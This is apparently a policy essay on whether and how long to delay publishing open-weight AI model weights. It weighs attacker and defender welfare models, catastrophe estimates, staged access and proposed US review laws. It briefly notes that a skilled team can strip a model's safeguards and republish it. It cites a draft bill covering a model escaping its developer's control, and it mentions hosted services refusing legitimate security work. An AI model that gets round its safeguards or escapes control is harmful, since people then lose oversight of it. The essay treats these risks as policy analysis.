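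Benefit and harm affect the break-even delay only through their ratio. If a substitute makes the withheld model half as useful to everyone, the benefit falls to 50 and the harm to 500, but the break-even delay remains 16 days. The decision matters less, but the best length of the delay is the same. Similar models reduce the benefit lost during a delay, which is why people often argue that a delay hardly matters, but they also reduce the harm that the test prevents.

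Substitutes change the longest worthwhile delay when they help one group more than another. If only attackers have a fairly good substitute, the harm might fall to 500 while the benefit stays at 100, which shortens the longest worthwhile delay to 5 days. If only ordinary users have one, the benefit might fall to 50 while the harm stays at 1,000, which lengthens it to 39 days.

Commey builds his welfare model around this inequality. He divides the people affected into sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and scattered defenders. Sophisticated attackers can look for other ways to get a capability, such as stealing weights, training a model on a hosted model's answers or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get. The defenders include many small organisations and volunteers who lack the sophisticated attackers' alternatives or cannot lawfully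 use them.

The model compares four release policies. A developer can keep the model on a controlled service, or give it to selected defenders first and to the public later. It can also publish the weights at once, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. The value of each policy is

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\bigl[b(t) - H(t)\bigr]\,dt - I$$

Here $b(t)$ is the flow of benefits, $H(t)$ is now the flow of expected harm, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $I$ is a one-off loss, such as losing the ability to recall the weights. Harm rises with casual misuse and with the gap in capability between sophisticated attackers and defenders.

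Sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at rate $\lambda_S$ and defenders at rate $\lambda_D$. If the developer never releases the weights, the difference in the discounted time for which the two groups can expect to have the capability is

$$A_S - A_D = \frac{\lambda_S - \lambda_D}{(\lambda_S + \rho)(\lambda_D + \rho)}$$

This is positive, meaning that restriction favours sophisticated attackers, exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do ($\lambda_S > \lambda_D$). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

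The attackers' advantage takes time to build. At those rates, 2.8 per cent of sophisticated attackers and 2.1 per cent of defenders would have a substitute after 11 days, rising to 61 and 50 per cent after a year. A short delay therefore holds up both groups almost equally, unless the attackers already had a substitute when it began. In that case, Commey concludes, restriction is justified only if the casual misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users give up.

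A release does not always help defenders more, even when attackers find substitutes for the model faster. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. After a year, an immediate release has added 0.68 units of expected capability to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders. In another example, defenders find substitutes faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders. The speeds show whom a restriction delays, but judging the restriction also requires considering what each group would do with the model.

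### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window protects people only if the selected defenders finish installing their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey gives the probability for a window of length $\tau$ as

$$\Pr = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the rate at which defenders complete deployment. His illustrative value is 2.5 a year, or about 146 days on average. With attackers at 0.95 a year, the formula gives about 7 per cent for 11 days, 14 per cent for 23 days and 66 per cent for 264 days, the lengths of the waits for Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and GPT-2. These are calculations from assumed rates, not estimates of what happened in those cases. However long the window, the chance can never exceed 72 per cent, because some attackers find a substitute first.

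The deployment rate can make more difference than the window.

| Length of window | Deployment takes 146 days on average (Commey's assumption) | 63 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 16% | 54% |
| 23 days | 14% | 30% | 79% |
| 264 days | 66% | 85% | 96% |

If defenders need 14 days on average, an 11-day window gives them the same chance as a window of about 143 days at Commey's slower rate. Paying for more people to check and install repairs could therefore help defenders as much as months of delay.

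The 63 days in the middle column come from industry data on how long software companies take to fix known flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure in a rival model of release timing. It is probably too short for the table, because defenders must also find a flaw before they can fix it. The formula describes a single typical deployment and leaves out faulty repairs, organisations that were not invited, and leaks from the chosen defenders.

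Landolt and colleagues favour delay more strongly than Commey does. In their model, a developer decides how many weeks defenders will have a new AI system before attackers get it. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from the published patch. When both sides received each better system at the same time, attacks became more frequent and defenders ended up little better off. Giving defenders a period of exclusive access improved the result.

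For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of what each model could do, some window was better than immediate release in 80 to 95 per cent of the trials, depending on the pair of models.

The researchers' preference for a window follows partly from how they set up their model. Attackers in it keep the previous generation of AI until the window closes, so they can't find a substitute on their own, which is the possibility at the centre of Commey's work. The researchers also assumed the cost of delay, picking a value from the range in which the best window was neither zero nor the whole period. A higher cost gives a shorter window, and having one flaw to fix instead of two cuts the best window from 168 days to 84. The ability scores come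 from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing five security experts who read benchmark results. The model is good evidence that a head start matters more than a shared improvement, but weak evidence for any particular number of days.

### What Commey's model recommends

With Commey's illustrative values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. He warns against reading this as a recommendation, partly because 1.72 years is close to the two-year limit he set. To test how much the result depended on his assumptions, he varied 13 inputs together and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations, then repeated the test with wider ranges.

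| Policy | Best at this share of combinations | With wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate open weights, minimally restricted | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Immediate release with safeguards is the best option in 43.6 per cent of the combinations Commey tested, but that is not the probability that it is the right choice. Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges he had chosen, and nobody knows whether the real values are equally likely to fall anywhere within them. An analyst who included more cases of severe misuse would find controlled access best more often, even though the actual risks were the same. The table shows this sensitivity, where open release with safeguards leads controlled access by 25 percentage points in one column and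 by about one in the other.

How the results change with the assumptions is more useful than the totals. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least casual misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. Its share fell from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the assumed benefits of openness rose. The speed at which attackers find substitutes mattered less, moving the share from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. A defender-first window came first in 642 combinations, but its lead was negligible in 118 of them.

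Commey lists the quantities that someone would have to measure before using the model for a real decision:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long defenders need, at what cost, and whether they may lawfully use it;
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers could act only because the weights were easy to get, and how much harm they would do;
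- how much extra defence a wider public would produce, and whether a given capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection;
- how often hosted services refuse legitimate security work, as happened to Hugging Face, and how quickly a user can get a refusal lifted.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones do not fill the first two gaps, because they show when a comparable model came out but not when a given attacker or hospital could use it.

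In the starting values, Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62 per cent of casual misuse because casual users will not remove them. Tse and colleagues note that casual users don't have to, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and publish the altered copy for anyone to download. If this happens soon after a release, the safeguards could deter much less casual misuse, which would weaken the case for the policy that ranks first most often in Commey's results.

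His four policies also leave out closed windows like those Moonshot and Mistral ran, so we can't tell from his results whether an 11-day closed window is better than none.

### When one catastrophe outweighs the average

An average can hide a small chance of a disaster large enough to outweigh every ordinary benefit. We can add a separate catastrophe with a harm of 1,000,000 to the invented example and assume that the test catches 30 per cent of these hazards too.

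| Chance of the catastrophe | Value of immediate release | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 70 | Test first if the result takes less than about 27 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | −20 | Test first if the result takes less than about 53 days, otherwise never release |
| 1 in 1,000 | −920 | Never release, even after a clean test |

In the bottom row the test is worthless again, because even a clean result would leave the expected harm far above the benefit. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance for an event that has never happened, yet the best decision depends on which is right. People who worry about catastrophe can fairly object that an exact break-even point is falsely reassuring.

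*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the harm from AI that lets an extra 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion.

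*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that increase means 1,200 more expected deaths a year, a tenth of the other estimate. Both estimates rely on judgement about events with almost no record, so a tenfold disagreement is unsurprising.

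Twelve days of a $100 billion annual risk comes to about $3.3 billion. By Nagle and Yue's figures, users would pay $12 million to $40 million more during 12 days without any open models. But the $3.3 billion applies only if the release raises the risk by that much. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $33 million, which is within the range of the users' losses. The comparison also leaves out what research and language projects lose, and delaying one model takes away much less than removing all open models would.

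A short delay may not be the right response to this danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, specialists in the same survey expected the risk to return almost to its original level if governments required the most advanced models to keep their weights closed and resist jailbreaks, and if companies that make DNA to order screened their customers. That supports withholding a dangerous model indefinitely. A 12-day wait helps only if the developer might learn enough in that time to cancel the release, or if others can put a defence in place.

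Astral Codex Ten argues that an imagined catastrophe justifies political effort in advance only if waiting for the first warning would be too late. It argues that hacking fails this test because governments would respond to serious attacks long before the internet collapsed. It says the same is likely true of biological terrorism, since AI would probably make small attacks somewhat worse before it made enormous ones possible. It acknowledges the argument's main weakness: such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

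His argument concerns campaigns for a ban, which are a far greater burden than a few days of testing. It also depends on governments being able to act after the warning. They could forbid further releases, but they could not retrieve the open weights that had made the attack possible, so a late response would mainly protect people from future models.

Tse and colleagues set limits on capability instead of multiplying uncertain probabilities. They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer cannot monitor its use or rely on its safeguards. This is a reasonable way to handle a risk that nobody can measure, though someone still has to decide how much benefit to give up for the extra margin of safety. The risks from individually acceptable releases can also add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.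 If 30 releases each carry an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3 per cent.

### Losses that nobody adds up

Opponents of delay have an equally serious objection to the calculation. A feared attack is easy to include, but the small losses caused by waiting are easy to miss because they fall on people who may never know what they lost. A student chooses another topic, a start-up drops a plan, or a developer fixes a fault one model later than they could have. Tse and colleagues list independent scrutiny, reproducible research, adaptation to neglected languages and less concentrated market power among the benefits of open weights. None of these benefits has a market price.

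Leaving out the benefits to research and competition biases the result towards longer delays. If including them raises the benefit in the example from 100 to 125, the longest worthwhile delay falls from 16 days to 12. Commey's model combines these benefits with privacy and local control in a single assumed number for each policy. His results were at least as sensitive to those numbers as to how quickly attackers found substitutes.

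The developer is also poorly placed to choose the numbers. Commey observes that a company selling controlled access keeps the revenue while other people bear the lost research and weaker defences, so it may restrict a model for too long. A company that wants to weaken a competitor or establish a technical standard may instead publish too soon, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

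An assessor who cannot estimate these losses can still calculate how large they would have to be to change the decision. In the original example, an 11-day delay for the test remains worthwhile until the true benefit of the weights reaches about 132, so the research, competition and other benefits missing from the estimate of 100 would have to add about a third to it. That would be surprising for a small update to a familiar model, but it is quite plausible for the first downloadable model of a new kind, which many interpretability researchers are waiting to study.

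## How to set a delay that costs less

A developer that holds back a model's weights for 30 days can cause much smaller losses by announcing the release date at launch, letting independent researchers experiment on the weights in the meantime, and publishing its test results.

| Choice | Term that lowers the cost | Who loses less | Added risk or expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models the delay covers | Only those above a stated level of a dangerous skill | Small adopters and language projects | A dangerous model may score below the level |
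| How long it lasts | Only as long as the planned tests need | Everyone who needs the weights | Hurried testers miss more hazards |
| What ends it | A date announced at launch, which only named findings can move | Adopters and hosting companies with hardware to book | Repairs may be unfinished on the date |
| Who gets access meanwhile | The public through a hosted service, researchers through white-box access, defenders through early access | Researchers, defenders and ordinary users | Staff time, computing costs and leaks |
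| What the developer publishes afterwards | Test results, changes to the model and repairs completed | Researchers and adopters | Some details could help attackers |

### Setting the scope and preparing for release

A limit based on company size is the easiest to check. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that covers developers of very large models only if AI brings them over $500 million annually or their yearly AI research costs exceed $1 billion. This would spare universities and start-ups, but it would also let a small company release a dangerous model untested. A limit based on dangerous capabilities matches the risk more closely, but someone has to test every candidate, including small models, since even the smaller version of GLM-5.3 could build a working attack.

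Developers also need to know which models a review will cover. The White House set up a voluntary review scheme in June 2026 that uses classified benchmarks to decide which models it covers, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but a developer that cannot run them cannot predict whether it will face a delay. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* says developers can ask officials whether a model qualifies, which partly solves this problem.

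A developer can shorten a delay without cutting tests by starting the tests before the hosted launch. It can also publish the model's design at launch, along with a file of random numbers in the same format as the weights, so that hosting companies and well-equipped adopters can set up their machines before the real weights arrive. This takes little effort and gives attackers no new capability, though it shows rivals the design early.

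Early access for researchers costs more, and they will not be able to run some experiments through a remote service that protects the weights. Many researchers who would use early access also need money for computing. Funders could make renewal depend on regular reports of results, as Stinckwich and colleagues recommend for publicly funded AI systems.

### A date or a condition

A fixed release date helps anyone who has to prepare. A company that rents 64 accelerators from the announced date, at about $4,600 a day, wastes about $46,000 if the release slips by ten days. But a developer who has promised a date may keep to it even after a bad test result.

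Alternatively, the developer can set an evidence condition and release the weights once it has learned or achieved something specific. Thinking Machines Lab used a loose condition of this kind in July 2026. It published Inkling's weights at launch but only previewed Inkling-Small, whose weights would follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Both sets of weights were out by 31 July, about two weeks later. Nobody outside the company could have planned for that date, but the wait was short. OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss in July 2025 was harder on adopters because the company gave no new date.

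Commey would tie a defender-first window to milestones rather than to the calendar alone. The milestones could include tested patches, protection for particular systems and open-source components, and help for organisations that could not otherwise install the patches. In his example, a one-year window works only 11 per cent of the time if defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and attackers take three months to find a substitute.

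Someone independent should confirm that defenders have reached the milestones. One candidate is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026. It is meant to check and rank software flaws found with AI, then pass them to people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly repairs follow. Milestones can also keep a model closed indefinitely, because volunteers who maintain open-source software may never clear their backlog.

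A developer can combine the two approaches by announcing a date, listing the findings that would move it, and capping any extension at a stated number of days. Halfway through, it reports whether any of those findings has appeared, so that adopters have some notice. When the extension runs out, it either releases the weights or cancels the release. Cancellation is a serious loss to people who were waiting, but it frees them to commit to another model.

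### When the tests settle nothing

Tests often end without a clear answer, so the developer also needs a default. It can release unless a test produces a named finding, or hold the weights until there is enough evidence that they are safe to release. The better default is whatever it would do without a test. In the earlier example, where release brings a benefit of 100 and a hazardous model does harm worth 1,000, release is the better choice if the chance of a hazard is below 10 per cent. The developer should therefore release by default at 2 per cent, but at 15 per cent it should hold the model until a test gives it good reason to think the risk is lower.

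Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would allow release by default. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

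These limits protect developers from vague or political objections. They suit hosted models better than open weights, because a judge can halt a service at any time but cannot recall downloaded copies. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the court case would come after that. A developer could publish the weights before a judge had heard the case, unless the evaluators had examined the model well before release.

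Slow testing can benefit a developer whether the default is to release the weights or to hold them. If the developer may release unless someone finds a problem, it has little reason to look hard for one. It may also be in no hurry to finish testing when it must hold the weights until they pass, because it remains the model's only seller until then. A regulator can counter both incentives by specifying the tests and setting a deadline for completing them.

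### Thinking Machines' staged release

Thinking Machines Lab proposed the more cautious default in July 2026. Developers would consider whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its guardrails, and whether the organisations that would face attacks are ready. Before publishing the weights, a developer could offer monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. The developer would widen access only when the evidence supported it, and would always choose the most open option the evidence allowed.

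The company acknowledges that defenders need capable models to build defences, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse the model. It adds that the stages must move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. A model too risky to publish today could become acceptable later as defences improve.

Neither monitored access nor hosted fine-tuning lets an interpretability researcher read activations, so a developer following this plan should add remote white-box access.

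No one seems to have published a detailed reply to the proposal, but experience with other releases suggests several objections. One is that evidence from one stage may not show the risks of the next, since API logs reveal little about what attackers could do after retraining the model.

Vetting is also slow and may favour well-known organisations. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with each customer approved individually. Under such a system, a volunteer who maintains a widely used program might wait a long time or not know how to apply.

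Even approved defenders may be unable to use a hosted model. Hugging Face's records contained stolen credentials that it did not want to send to another company. Commey suggests giving such defenders a private copy of the model to run on their own systems. He also suggests an emergency mode on the hosted service, with approval for one case at a time, isolated workspaces and logs that nobody can secretly alter. The private copy solves the confidentiality problem but adds another place from which the weights could leak.

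The fine-tuning stage would also bring Thinking Machines income. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company planned to make money from Tinker instead of charging for API use. Announcing an end date would reassure customers that the company was not prolonging the stage for the income.

A model such as Inkling adds little risk beyond that of models already available, so releasing it in several stages would delay users for little gain in safety. Stages would matter more for the more powerful successors that Axios reports Thinking Machines was already training.

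### Official proposals for a waiting period

No American law appears to impose a fixed waiting period on open weights, but a bill before Congress would require reviews of powerful models before release. The bill goes further than President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

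クラウド Watch reports in *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) that the US AI safety review excludes open-weight models, and in the headline describes this as a strange place to draw the line. The exclusion is strange because a mistaken release is hardest to correct when the weights are open.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order's purely voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". On 10 November, he and Mike Lawler, a Republican colleague, introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first releasing them and before deploying substantially changed versions. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that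 could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It could extend a review once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline prevents an endless delay, but a dangerous model could be deployed by default if the agency is too understaffed to meet it.

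The review would come before the model's first release, so it would postpone that release rather than create a closed window. It could still help people who need weights if the developer published them as soon as the review ended. It is unclear whether a developer that had already launched a hosted model would need a second review to publish that model's weights. If it did, the two reviews could take up to 120 days in total, longer than the 99 days between Kimi K3 and its successor.

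Gottheimer has also proposed the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. If both bills passed and the reviews covered open weights, federal agencies would wait longer for American models and could not use Chinese ones on government devices in the meantime.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November but that it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

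Other American measures affect the timing of a release without setting a waiting period. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop a release, which could delay unsafe models indefinitely without delaying safe ones. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new model, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. A well-prepared developer could write the report while finishing its tests.

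A mandatory wait might also face a challenge in court. It is unclear whether American law treats model weights as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Those protections would probably mean short deadlines and quick access to a judge, which would also reduce the cost to adopters.

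The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes protecting companies from antitrust law if they release open weights on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The think tank argues that one-off releases make it hard for people who build on open models to plan. A schedule would help small adopters most, though the antitrust protection could weaken competition elsewhere.

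### Signs that a delay is failing

| What goes wrong | Visible sign | What to ask the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated a question beforehand | The announcement gives a length but names no test | The test, and the result that would stop the release |
| The results never appear | The weights come with capability scores but no safety findings | A summary of each test and of any change to the model |
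| The delay keeps growing | A new date arrives without a new finding | The reason for the extension and its final day |
| Early access goes only to commercial partners | Every recipient is a customer, supplier or investor | The selection rules, and a list of completed repairs |
| A safety reason covers a commercial wait | Sales begin at once, but no testing team or timetable exists | The start and end dates of each test |
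| An equal model appears elsewhere | The release date stays the same after a rival publishes its weights | A new comparison on the dangerous skill |

One sign is rarely proof. Z.ai, whose model card for GLM-5.3 gave no safety results, may still have done useful work during the wait.

The list of people with early access needs the same scrutiny. Commey warns that without records of completed repairs, outsiders cannot tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection". He recommends recording when the developer announced the model, opened the hosted service and released the weights, and when particular groups began using the model.

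A rival release can make even a careful delay pointless. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a case in which DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of an open-weight release, but without comparable evaluations. If such a model appears during a delay and matches the withheld one on the dangerous skill, not just on a general index, the developer should normally release early, because attackers no longer need to wait. Commey would also reopen the decision if running costs fell sharply, if someone removed the model's guardrails, or if promised protections failed to appear.

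Developers could try to prevent this by agreeing to wait together. Competitors who agree to keep products off the market risk breaking antitrust law, so an amendment from Representative Latta of Ohio would exempt companies that coordinate delays solely to reduce AI security risks. Companies could also use the exemption to cover an agreement meant mainly to protect their sales, and developers abroad would not have to join.

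### A completed review

The developer, model and figures in this example are invented. The developer opens a hosted service on 1 March and promises to release the weights on 31 March. It is delaying the weights because the model is better at building cyberattacks than any model people can download. It says it will use the delay to test whether a skilled team can retrain the model to take over a simulated company network in more than 10 of 100 attempts. If the team can, the developer may extend the delay once, by up to 30 days, and must then release the weights or cancel the release. If not, it will release them on the promised date. The team finishes on 16 March with 4 successes in 100 attempts.

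| Group | Loss from the window | Term that reduced it | Loss that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | No weights for 30 days | Twelve independent teams ran experiments remotely from 6 March, with freedom to publish | Other teams waited, and the service blocked some experiments |
| Competitors | Eight hosting companies could not sell the model, which would have cost customers $416,000 | The developer capped its price at 20 per cent above its running cost | Customers lost $109,000, and the hosts made no sales |
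| Small adopters | Clinics that cannot send records out kept using an older model | The date was public from the start, and a small version of the model came out on 1 March | Clinics that needed the large model and 20 days to prepare lost 10 days |
| Defenders | Software projects outside the programme waited | Twenty-five projects had access from 1 March, with paid help for repairs | They fixed 48 of 60 serious flaws, leaving 12 open at release |

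The estimate of customers' losses is based on the same assumed costs, prices and sales as the earlier example, in which the developer is the only seller of its model. The cap reduces the developer's profit by about $200,000, so the developer would accept one only if it were committed to safety or a regulator pressured it.

The reviewer should approve the release on 31 March, since the named finding did not appear. The second half of the window also helped, because defenders had fixed only 33 flaws by 16 March. But the test result was a narrow pass. Four successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate as high as almost 10 per cent. The testers then did nothing for 15 days, when they could have run another 400 attempts without delaying the release. At the same success rate, those attempts would have lowered the upper limit to about 6 per cent.
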